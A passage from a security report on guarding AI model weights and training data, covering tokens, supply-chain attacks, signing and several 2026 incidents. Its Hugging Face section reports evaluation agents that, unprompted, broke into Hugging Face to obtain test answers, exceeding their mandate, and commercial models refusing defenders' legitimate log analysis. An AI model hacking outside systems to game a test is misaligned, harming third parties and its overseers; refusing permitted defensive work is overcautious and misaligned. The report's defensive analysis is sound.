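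Encryption at rest, which Snowflake and Salesforce both offer, would not have prevented these thefts. A typical cloud storage service encrypts each file with a data key, then encrypts that data key with a master key held in a separate key service. When a request arrives, the storage service checks the credential and whether its holder may read the file. If so, it has the key service decrypt the data key, then decrypts the file and sends it over an encrypted connection. A thief with an engineer's credential therefore gets the same readable file that the engineer would.

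The MOVEit thieves had to take control of the server's software to decrypt files, but a thief with a stolen credential does not need to do that.

Some services let a customer control a file's encryption key separately from the file, so an account needs permission to read the file and permission to use its key. This protects against mistakes, because an account with overly broad access to storage still cannot open a checkpoint without permission to use the key. But any account that loads the model needs both permissions, and a thief who steals that account's credential gets both.

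As with file transfer, encrypting before upload is the stronger protection. Snowflake's customers could not easily have done this with the records they wanted to search, because a data warehouse has to read data to answer queries about it. But a storage service only has to keep a checkpoint's bytes and return them, so a laboratory can store its weights in a form the service cannot read. It can then concentrate on which machines receive the key, which the later section on attestation covers.

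### Short-lived tokens

Anthropic's guide recommends replacing permanent keys and shared passwords with short-lived tokens. A password works until someone changes it, while a short-lived token stops working at a set time, often within an hour after a central login system issues it.

Tokens that expired after an hour would have made a great difference to Snowflake's customers. Their credentials passed from an infected computer to a criminal and were sometimes then sold, so such a token would usually have expired before the attacker could use it. Short-lived tokens would have helped much less in the Drift case, because the thief also had the refresh tokens, which can be used to obtain new access tokens.

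A service can make refresh tokens harder to misuse by issuing a new one at every exchange and cancelling the old one. If a thief and the genuine application both present the same token, the service can detect the reuse and cancel the whole connection. This limits how long a thief can go unnoticed, though the thief may export data before being detected.

An hour is long enough to copy a model's weights. A 10 gigabit per second connection, which is ordinary in a data centre, can transfer the 2 TB model from the first section in about 27 minutes. Expiry therefore works well against a credential that leaked last month, but a laboratory needs other controls to stop an intruder who is already on a machine that holds a live token, because expiry gives little protection there.

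### Narrow permissions

A token can also limit what its holder may do. If Drift's tokens had only allowed adding new contacts and looking up a few fields, the attacker could not have exported support cases or searched them for keys. Larsen and colleagues observed the attacker requesting data about cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities, a wide range for a website chat tool. Companies have a reason to grant broad access, because a chat agent is more useful if it can recognise an existing customer and see their open complaint. But each added permission increases the damage to the company if the chat supplier's tokens are stolen.

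Narrow permissions would have reduced the loss when UNC5537 used the login of someone who needed only a few Snowflake tables, but they would not have kept the group out of the accounts.

A laboratory can restrict access to weights even more tightly, because very few people or programs need to read the file. A researcher who studies a model's answers only needs permission to send it prompts. A server that runs the model for customers needs to read the weights but has no reason to change them. If the server's credential is read-only, a thief who steals it could copy the weights but not replace the stored file with an altered version. Only the training system and the people who approve releases need write permission, and the laboratory can watch those few credentials much more closely than it could watch everyone's.

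### Device-bound login

A password is sent to the service at login, so anyone who intercepts or copies it can use it from another device. In device-bound login, a security chip creates a pair of linked keys and keeps the private key inside the device. At each login, the service sends a new random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature with the matching public key. Because the number changes each time, a recorded signature can't be reused. Passkeys and hardware security keys also tie the signature to the website's address, so the real site won't accept a signature made for a fake login page.

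Hardware-bound credentials would very likely have stopped the Snowflake thefts, since an infostealer that copies saved passwords does not extract a private key from a chip. An ordinary second factor would probably have been enough too. The Anthropic guide recommends hardware instead because attackers can intercept codes sent by text message, and because AI now makes it easy to get through defences that rely on being tedious. It also recommends that stolen credentials alone should never be enough to get into a production system or a sensitive internal tool.

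Device-bound login leaves a gap after the user signs in. The service normally gives the browser a session token so the user does not have to sign in again on every page, and malware may be able to copy that token. To close the gap, the service must also bind the token to the device and ask for a fresh signature when the browser uses it.

Better login protection for employees would not have stopped the Drift thief, who never logged in as an employee. The equivalent protection for connected software is a token that works only with a private key on the supplier's server. Tokens copied from Drift would then have been useless on another machine. An intruder who controlled Drift's servers could still have used the tokens there, but investigators would have had fewer places to look for misuse.

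Programs need this protection at least as much as people do. When a training job saves checkpoints unattended, no one is there to enter a code from a phone, so engineers often give such jobs permanent keys. Misused credentials also played a part in the breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others. Anthropic's guide recommends tying calls between production services to the identity of the hardware as well.

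### Network allow-lists

The address restrictions that suit transfer servers also work for accounts, where they are called network allow-lists. Snowflake customers could have allowed logins only from their offices and their staff's private network, which would have blocked a thief who had a correct password but connected from elsewhere.

An allow-list would probably have worked against the Drift thief too. Google's advisory lists 20 internet addresses that the attacker used. Eighteen belonged to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and the other two to the cloud companies DigitalOcean and Amazon. A Salesforce customer that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers would have refused the Tor connections. The allow-list would have to name individual servers, because one that accepted all Amazon addresses would also have accepted the attacker's Amazon machine.

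An address shows where a request comes from but not who sent it, so an intruder inside an approved network passes an address check. Anthropic's guide therefore treats network divisions as a backup defense and recommends that each service check the cryptographic identity of its callers. A laboratory can use both checks for weight storage, because the legitimate callers are a known set of machines in known places.

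### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic, October 2026

Cathedral is a security startup founded by four former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency. On 26 October 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that Cathedral's AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, writes that the agents got in through ordinary business software from outside suppliers, used for administration, sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, some of them about Anthropic's advanced models.

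Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said that Cathedral did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with its AI, Claude. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off the access the same day.

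Neither company has publicly named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders cannot tell which login control would have kept the agents out. If a flaw let the agents bypass the login, a hardware key would not have helped. Narrow permissions are a more reliable protection because they limit the loss however the intruder gets in. The range of material that Cathedral reached suggests either several separate break-ins or business products with wide access to each other's data. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, said in Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) that connecting outside applications to company systems is already an enormous problem for everyone.

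Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the intrusion meant for national security. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's software before it gave up and turned to a supplier's. If so, the 12 hours cover only the part that succeeded, and the agents were less capable than that figure suggests. It would also make suppliers a greater concern, because attackers who fail against a laboratory's own software can switch to software it bought. RAND's SL3 requires suppliers to be as secure as the laboratory, and by Anthropic's account at least one of its suppliers was not.

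They also disagree about whether the test followed the rules. Chowdhary reports that Cathedral carried it out under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, while Anthropic said that Cathedral broke the programme's rules and did not disclose all of its testing. The version of the rules that Anthropic published in May 2026 allows researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. They may not read communications except by accident or keep any data, and they need written confirmation before telling anyone else. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Opening one Slack message might be a fair way to prove that the agents could read Slack, but reading hundreds would not be, and the public accounts give no numbers.

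Cathedral and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in this case. Cathedral sells security services and had raised $160 million from investors within months of its founding, so it benefits from the publicity that a well-known victim brings. Anthropic has customers to reassure. The incentives for researchers are also odd. Under the May rules, reporting a flaw that an outside supplier has to fix earns a discretionary $100, although a flaw of roughly that kind led to this intrusion.

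### Business systems and the path to the weights

Anthropic's statement that the weights were out of reach is probably true. Cathedral had a strong commercial reason to announce reaching them, and the press accounts of its report contain no such claim. But the incident was a weak test of the barrier between Anthropic's business systems and its weights. Cathedral says it held back, and Anthropic shut it out the same day. A thief would have tried to stay longer and use what they found in the first systems.

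The Drift attack shows what a thief might look for there. Slack messages and meeting transcripts can contain passwords and keys, as well as research methods. Salary records and job offers could help someone choose an employee to bribe, which is one of the methods on RAND's list. IT systems are the most concerning because many companies use them to reset passwords and install software on staff laptops. If the IT system can take over the laptop of an engineer who has access to the weights, an attacker who controls that system could get from one network to the other. The public accounts don't specify which IT systems Cathedral reached or what those systems could control.

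A laboratory can reduce this risk by planning on the assumption that outsiders will eventually read its business systems. It can search chat and support messages for credentials and revoke any it finds, as Google advised Drift's customers to do. It can use separate IT tools and administrators for the machines that have access to weights. It can also restrict the weight store to approved hardware, so that a password copied from Slack is not enough to open it.

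It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a laboratory has done all this. An unnamed US official quoted by Tangermann worried that if a new startup could get in, "potentially, the Chinese aren't far behind". Anthropic said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. That is some reassurance, but how much depends on how far back the logs go and whether the suppliers kept any. Anthropic's monitoring detected "some" of Cathedral's activity, which implies that it missed the rest until Cathedral reported it. A quieter intruder who sent no report could have gone undetected.

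The statement about weights would be easier to check, because the weight store should have few legitimate readers. An outside investigator could compare every recorded read with an approved job, confirm that nobody had altered the log, and test whether the IT systems Cathedral entered had any control over the machines that hold the weights.

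## A poisoned software package and a training-data supplier: LiteLLM and Mercor

In March 2026 criminals stole credentials by planting malicious code in open-source software that companies installed themselves, whereas the Drift thief took tokens that a supplier already held. They first compromised Trivy, a security scanner, which gave them the credentials to publish poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models. Those versions stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. One of the companies affected was Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

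### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, checks software for known flaws. Many projects run it automatically in their build pipeline, the steps that test, package and publish a program. The cloud security company Wiz (2026) dates Trivy's compromise to 19 March and attributes it to credentials that nobody had replaced after an earlier breach. The attackers released a version of Trivy that stole credentials from the machines that ran it. Aqua tried to shut them out, but on 22 March they published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public. Aqua took this as confirmation that the attackers had regained access.

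LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy. The project distributes its library through the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site from which programmers install Python software. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), the project's own notice, reports that someone uploaded a malicious version directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, apparently through a maintainer's account. A second malicious version followed soon after. Dholakia and Jaffer believe the credentials came from the Trivy compromise. The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and did not change its public source code, so a customer who inspected the source would have found nothing wrong.

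The malicious releases searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to other servers. They sent what they found to a web address that resembled the project's own. LiteLLM was a good target because it needs keys to send requests to AI services, so the machines it runs on usually hold some.

### How long the releases were available, and to whom

The releases came out on 24 March, as Dholakia and Jaffer report. SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* wrongly dates them to 27 March, a day when the project updated its notice.

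Their figure of about 40 minutes for the exposure seems too low. PyPI, which runs the download site, says in its *Incident Report* (2026) that two hours and 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine, when the site blocks further downloads. By its records, the first complaint arrived 79 minutes after the upload, when a 40-minute window would already have closed.

The download figures also support PyPI's account. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, and the malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads. Over 152 minutes, that is about 780 a minute, a little under half the usual traffic, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of installations take whatever version is newest. Over 40 minutes, it would be almost 3,000 a minute, far more than the usual traffic for all versions together.

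The number of affected organisations is much less certain. An automated pipeline may install the same package hundreds of times a day, and some machines may have held no credentials to steal, so 119,000 downloads could mean far fewer victims. Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives an early estimate of at least 1,000 business software environments for the whole campaign. Mercor later described itself as one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) also gives a figure of thousands, but it is an AI-written summary of news coverage and adds no independent evidence. These are all rough estimates, and none separates companies from the software pipelines they run.

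### What happened at Mercor

Mercor recruits specialists, including doctors, lawyers and engineers. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025. RAND's SL3 would require such a supplier to be as secure as the laboratories it serves, a demanding standard for a three-year-old company that has grown so quickly.

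About a week after the LiteLLM releases, Mercor confirmed a breach linked to them. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks cyberattacks, lists Mercor as the first organisation to publicly acknowledge harm from the campaign. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have copied about 4 TB of Mercor's data, including 939 GB of source code. SANS attributes the campaign to a different group, TeamPCP, so the stolen credentials may have passed from one group to the other.

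Mercor, whose customers include several frontier laboratories, has not confirmed the claim that thieves took 4 TB of its data. That is twice the size of the 2 TB model in the first section, and copying it under a cap of 100 GB a day would have taken 40 days.

The laboratories were most concerned about their own material. Fortune (2026) relayed unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed some customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. A Meta spokesman confirmed that Meta had paused its work with Mercor and begun an investigation, according to a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Benzinga, OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while it investigated what the breach meant for its proprietary datasets, and said its users' data was unaffected. Benzinga also cites a *Wired* report that other laboratories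 were reconsidering their relationship with Mercor.

Contractors also sued, and one class action alleges that Mercor monitored its contractors' computers and shared the results with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the lawsuits' claims. If the allegation is true, Mercor may have held records of confidential work in progress as well as the finished datasets, and a laboratory that reviewed only the datasets it received would have underestimated what a breach could expose.

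Mercor (2026) published the results of its investigation on 25 June. It reported that the breach had affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and said it had no evidence of fraud. That subset could still be large, since even one per cent of five million is 50,000 people. Mercor also described the effect on customers' information as very limited, and gave a reason that outsiders can assess: many customers have the experts work on the customer's own platform, so much of the material never enters Mercor's systems.

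That arrangement is a useful control because the laboratory doesn't send its data to the specialists' employer, so it has one fewer copy to protect. But many outsiders then have accounts on the laboratory's own systems, and someone could steal or misuse those accounts.

### Why training methods are harder to guard than weights

A custom dataset can reveal how its buyer trains models. The instructions to the specialists may describe which abilities the laboratory wants to improve, what it counts as a good answer and how it breaks a hard task into steps. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND call this kind of know-how algorithmic insights and explain why the usual defences for weights protect it poorly.

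As the first section noted, methods take up little data and can leak in conversation. A document explaining one might be 100 kilobytes, a millionth of the data that the 100 GB cap would allow out in a day.

Methods also have to be readable by everyone who uses them, including the specialists who write the examples. If 300 contractors see a project's instructions, and the laboratory is 99.9 per cent confident that each will not leak them, the chance that at least one does is about 26 per cent, assuming each decides independently. This is the same calculation Nevo made about the 50 employees, but with a larger group and more trust in each person.

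Stealing training data usually gives a thief less than stealing a model, though. Instructions to contractors reveal what a laboratory wants its model to learn, but often not how the training software uses the examples. Using the data also takes computing power and skilled engineers, so a rival company or a state would gain far more from the Mercor data than an ordinary criminal. Extortionists who cannot use such data themselves can still sell it to a capable buyer.

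The study's experts think even weak attackers can get in through open-source software, and the LiteLLM campaign supports their view. The campaign began with a scanner, and its operators did not need to know which of LiteLLM's thousands of users had anything valuable.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, people used Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, without permission. They reportedly combined a contractor's access with knowledge from the Mercor breach. If those reports are right, even a "very limited" loss of customer information at a supplier can matter, because someone with partial access may need only a little more information.

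The unauthorised users could use the model but did not have its weights. Because the model runs on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic can record requests, block some of them and end a user's access by closing the account, but it can do none of this to someone running a stolen copy.

Unauthorised use can still do serious harm while it lasts. If a model can find software flaws, an intruder will still know the ones it found after the account is closed. Someone who collects enough of the model's answers can also train an imitation on them, although the imitation is usually weaker than the original and requires a volume of requests that a laboratory can look for. A laboratory should therefore treat unauthorised use as a breach and contain it within hours.

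This kind of access is in demand. When intruders broke into LiteLLM's systems again in October 2026, they looked mainly for keys to AI services, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). Such a key lets its holder use a model at someone else's expense.

Controlling use also requires different measures, because encrypting the weight file does not stop a person whose requests the server accepts. The server has to check at every request whether the account may use that model, regardless of what else the person knows. The laboratory should tie each contractor's account to an approved device and close the account when the work ends.

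### Pinned versions and waiting periods

A program like LiteLLM relies on many other packages, called its dependencies. By default, the installer often fetches the newest version of each. Pinning a dependency means naming the one version the installer may use, so a new release has no effect until someone changes the version number.

The March incident is good evidence that pinning works. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run bundle of the program and everything it needs, used pinned dependencies, and Dholakia and Jaffer report that customers who ran it were unaffected. But the project had not pinned Trivy, the scanner in its pipeline. If it had, the pipeline would probably have kept running an older, clean version, and the attackers would not have obtained the credentials this way.

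A version number alone is a weak pin because it only labels the file. A stronger pin includes a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The installer calculates the hash of the downloaded file and stops if it doesn't match the one on record. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, including the dependencies of dependencies. Including these indirect dependencies matters because many companies that never chose LiteLLM had it on their machines as a dependency of other software.

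PyPI has also made it safer to pin a package by version number. Since July 2026 it has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old, so a thief with a project's credentials can no longer add a malicious file to an old, trusted version. Seth Larson of PyPI, whom Willison quotes, knew of no case of this attack.

Pinned versions still have to be updated eventually, and a developer who updated the lock file on the morning of 24 March could have pinned the malicious release along with its hash. PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, in which the installer ignores anything published in the last few days (three, in its example). PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM releases after about two and a half hours, and those of telnyx, a second package that the same campaign poisoned, after three hours and 42 minutes. Even a one-day cooldown would have avoided both.

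A waiting period helps only if somebody discovers the malicious code during the delay, and if all users waited three days, fewer of them would run into new malware early. FutureSearch, which published *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), was the first to report the problem to PyPI, and 13 reports from concerned users sped up the response. But PyPI also works with security researchers who regularly scan new packages, so discovery does not depend entirely on victims. Waiting would be a poor choice only for packages that nobody scans.

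The larger drawback of waiting is that it delays security fixes. The file transfer breaches showed how much damage a known flaw can do before customers install a patch, and a three-day delay on every update would give attackers three more days to exploit such flaws. PyPI's answer is to pair the waiting period with a scanner that identifies urgent fixes and lets them through. This is a sensible compromise, but it makes the scanner a more valuable target, and the March attack began with a scanner.

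A frontier laboratory can apply both controls centrally by copying approved packages to an internal server after the waiting period and having its machines install only from there. The machines that handle weights then need no connection to PyPI. Approving fewer packages also leaves less to check. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including one from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it had never used Mistral's package.

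### Isolated build machines

Isolation is meant to limit the damage if pinning fails because someone chose a bad version. In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's managers explain that every step of their old pipeline ran in the same environment, where the passwords for publishing new releases were permanently stored. Trivy needed to read the code to scan it, but it could also read those passwords, which it didn't need.

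Dholakia and Jaffer report that by 30 March the project was publishing from a new pipeline with isolated environments. Its plan called for four: one for each of two kinds of test, one for security scans and one for publishing. With this division in place, the malicious Trivy would still have run, but it would have found the public code and none of the credentials needed to publish a release. LiteLLM has also adopted PyPI's short-lived publishing tokens, according to PyPI, so there is much less to steal between releases.

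Isolation looks like the most dependable of the controls that LiteLLM could have used in March. It would have stopped the attack from spreading even if nobody had known that Trivy was compromised, and it would work equally well against a malicious test tool or compiler.

The same principle applies to anyone who installs packages. If Mercor had installed one of the bad releases on a machine that held few credentials and could contact only approved addresses, the malware would have had little to take and nowhere to send it. Isolation is much harder on a laboratory's training cluster, because the training software has to run where the weights are, and a malicious package there can read them without a credential. The laboratory has to keep such packages out and block the weights from leaving in case one gets in.

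### Build provenance and the October release

Build provenance is a signed record of how software was built. When a pipeline builds a release, it records the source code, the build process and the hash of the finished file, then signs the record. A customer's installer can check the signature, confirm that the hash matches the downloaded file and verify that the source and process are the expected ones.

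The malicious March releases did not come from LiteLLM's pipeline, so they could not have carried a genuine provenance record from it. An installer that required one would have refused them, but customers could not require one because LiteLLM only began adding provenance to its pipeline after the attack. PyPI describes its version of this check as a way for users to notice that a release did not come through the usual process. That is useful to investigators, but an installer that doesn't check the record can still install a malicious release.

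The October compromise began with a mistake in May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental system. Staff noticed, removed the file from view and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, an intruder used the key to obtain a token with full control over the company's code repositories. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, which was available on PyPI for an hour and 43 minutes.

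Checking the signature would not have helped, because it was genuine and LiteLLM's pipeline had produced the file. Checking provenance might have helped a little more. Jensen and Wang explain that the intruder had redirected the pipeline to a different source repository, so an accurate record would have named a source that a careful customer did not expect. The waiting period would have been the simplest protection, as it would have been in March.

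In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with a method in which the pipeline proves its identity each time it signs. This leaves no stored key to steal, but it would not have prevented the October release, because the intruder controlled the pipeline.

LiteLLM had a rule that might have stopped the release. Normally, an authorised engineer had to start a release, and a special account tied to a physical device in the office had to approve it. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers publish, so that fixes could go out faster, and the intruder had stolen tokens from two of them. Jensen and Wang doubt that the stricter rule would have held for long, because anyone with the owner's token could have switched it off. A laboratory that requires a physical device to approve software or model releases therefore needs to make sure that nobody can remove the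 requirement without the same device.

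## The Hugging Face intrusion, and how downloaded weights are checked

The LiteLLM attackers put malicious code into a package that thousands of organisations install. Someone could do similar harm with a model, because many organisations download public weights from the same platform, Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) reports that it grew in 2025 to 13 million users, more than two million public models and over 500,000 public datasets. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of a common file format for models, reports that the platform hosted 2.7 million models by April 2026.

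Organisations rely on Hugging Face because downloading a trained model costs almost nothing compared with training one. More than 30 per cent of the Fortune 500 have verified accounts there. The 200 most popular models, about 0.01 per cent of the total, account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads, so an attacker who could alter those 200 would reach about half of the platform's downloads. The damage would also spread, because users adapt popular models and publish the results. They have built more than 113,000 models on the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

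### The intrusion of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its own services used. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the platform). It had also checked its published software packages and found them clean. It did not yet know whose agents had broken in.

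Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own. It had been measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release, and had reduced their usual refusals for the test, ExploitGym (OpenAI, 2026). The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and attacked the company to get them, though nobody had told them to.

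The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Hugging Face's later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The timeline reconstructs about 17,600 actions by the agents. Most of these actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or a related test.

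In August, OpenAI's technical report showed that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents had also held 14 Hugging Face credentials, all with write access, that users had left exposed online. Some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset on the platform.

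These findings are consistent with the statement that public models were untouched, but they make it less reassuring. The incident is good evidence that nobody tampered with public weights in July, but it does little to show that tampering was impossible. The agents were looking for test answers, and altering a popular model would not have helped them find any. With write access to several accounts, they could probably have changed some files, but it isn't clear whether the credentials they took from Hugging Face's own servers would have let them replace one of the most downloaded models.

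### Detection and response

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its staff fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. They advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

Hugging Face's team wanted AI to help analyse the attack log, but the commercial models they tried refused much of the work because the log was full of attack commands. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on their own machines and finished the job in hours, when it would usually take days. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. The advice is sensible, but it gives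 security teams another reason to make sure nobody has altered the weights they downloaded.

OpenAI took longer to notice. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company began investigating suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

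Axios reports that an internal team at OpenAI had earlier seen agents reaching the internet without permission, in late May, and that a security alert on 27 June led to an investigation but did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI already had a system that monitors its models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. It now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It also deactivated and encrypted the research model and cut off researchers' access to it.

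### Hashes

Hugging Face had to confirm that millions of public files were unchanged. The basic tool for this is the hash, the short string that the LiteLLM section described as a check on software packages. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. There are about 10^77 possible values, so an attacker cannot realistically make an altered file whose hash matches the original's.

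The calculation takes only about 33 minutes for a 2 TB model if the program processes one gigabyte per second, and less if it works on several files at once.

The value of a hash check depends on where the expected hash comes from. If a website lists the hash beside the download, an intruder who controls the site can replace both. A hash that the user recorded earlier avoids this problem, but it cannot show whether the bytes "were ever the right bytes" (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). Someone who downloads a model for the first time needs evidence from its publisher that the files are genuine.

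### File formats that can run code

An attacker can tamper with a model by changing its weights so that it behaves badly, or by hiding a program in the file. The second is possible because of pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and the computer follows them when it loads the file. These instructions can call other functions on the computer, so a malicious file could run code that steals credentials as soon as it is loaded, before anyone uses the model.

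Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to remove this risk. A safetensors file starts with a header of at most 100 MB that describes each block of weights, and the rest of the file contains the weights as numbers. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no place for instructions that the program could run. It is now the default on the platform, and in April 2026 it moved to the PyTorch Foundation, a neutral industry body (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026).

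Some popular Hugging Face repositories still contain pickle files. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3 per cent), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleFuzzer* cites an earlier finding that downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion a month in the two years to March 2025. But many of those repositories also offer the same model in a safe format. *PickleBall* (2025) puts downloads from such mixed repositories at 1.7 billion a month, so a good share of these users may have loaded the safe version.

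Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels the suspicious ones. Harmless models also use some of the functions that attackers use, so scanners can flag them by mistake. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, one of the scanners on the platform, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25 per cent. Staff who get that many false alarms will soon learn to ignore them. The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, wrongly flagged only 0.7 per cent and caught all 92 malicious files, though on a benchmark they built themselves.

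The alternative is a restricted loader, which blocks any function that is not on an approved list. It is safer, but the loader in the *PickleBall* study rejected 51 of 252 harmless models. A laboratory can avoid most of these problems by accepting only safetensors files and converting any pickle file it needs on an isolated machine with no credentials.

Safetensors does not protect against the first kind of tampering. A model with a neural backdoor, the hidden behaviour described in the first section, can still be a valid safetensors file, because the backdoor is in the values of the weights. The format also doesn't cover any separate code that comes with the model.

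### Signing a model, step by step

Model signing lets a downloader check a file against its publisher's word instead of the host's. The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the format. With the public log that many publishers of open-source software use, the process goes as follows:

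1. The publisher's program calculates a hash for every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It writes a manifest, a list with the path and hash of each file.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
4. It records the signature in a public log.
5. Before loading the model, the downloader's program checks who signed the manifest and whether the signature is valid. It then calculates the hash of each downloaded file and compares it with the manifest.

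With traditional signing, a publisher has to guard its private key for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes. The program signs the manifest and throws the key away. The certificate expires long before most people download the model, so their software also needs proof that the signature was made during those ten minutes. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* (2026) explains that this proof is either a trusted timestamp or the entry in the log.

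A publisher can also watch the log for signatures in its name that it did not make. If a laboratory does not want to announce an unreleased model in a public log, the specification allows it to sign with its own long-lived key or run a private copy of Sigstore instead.

Suppose a publisher signs a small model made up of three files, and an intruder at the host later changes one number in the second weight file. The table shows what a downloader would find. The hashes are invented and cut to their first eight characters.

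| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| settings.json | 7c1e09b4 | 7c1e09b4 | Match |
| weights-1.safetensors | a94f52d8 | a94f52d8 | Match |
| weights-2.safetensors | 3be07716 | d512c8ea | No match: refuse to load |

The intruder could edit the manifest to list d512c8ea, but that would invalidate the publisher's signature, which covers the whole manifest. The intruder could then sign the new manifest with another key. That signature would be valid, so the downloader's program has to require a particular signer. The intruder could also delete the signature, so the program has to treat an unsigned model as a failure. Many programs treat a missing signature as normal, which makes deletion the easiest way around the check.

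The program should also refuse files that the manifest does not list, since an extra file might contain code.

### What a signature cannot show

A signature does not show that the files were sound when the publisher signed them. If someone poisoned the training data, or altered a checkpoint before the release team received it, the publisher will sign a bad model and every check will succeed. An old version with a known fault also keeps its valid signature, so an intruder could replace the new version with it. To catch that, the downloader has to know which version to expect.

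Attackers can also take over the process that signs releases. Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) describes the December 2024 compromise of Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software. The first malicious releases came from the project's own release system and carried valid signed records of their origin. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen token, and those releases had no signed records. The records helped investigators tell the two batches apart, though they did not stop the first. LiteLLM's malicious release of October 2026 also carried a genuine signature.

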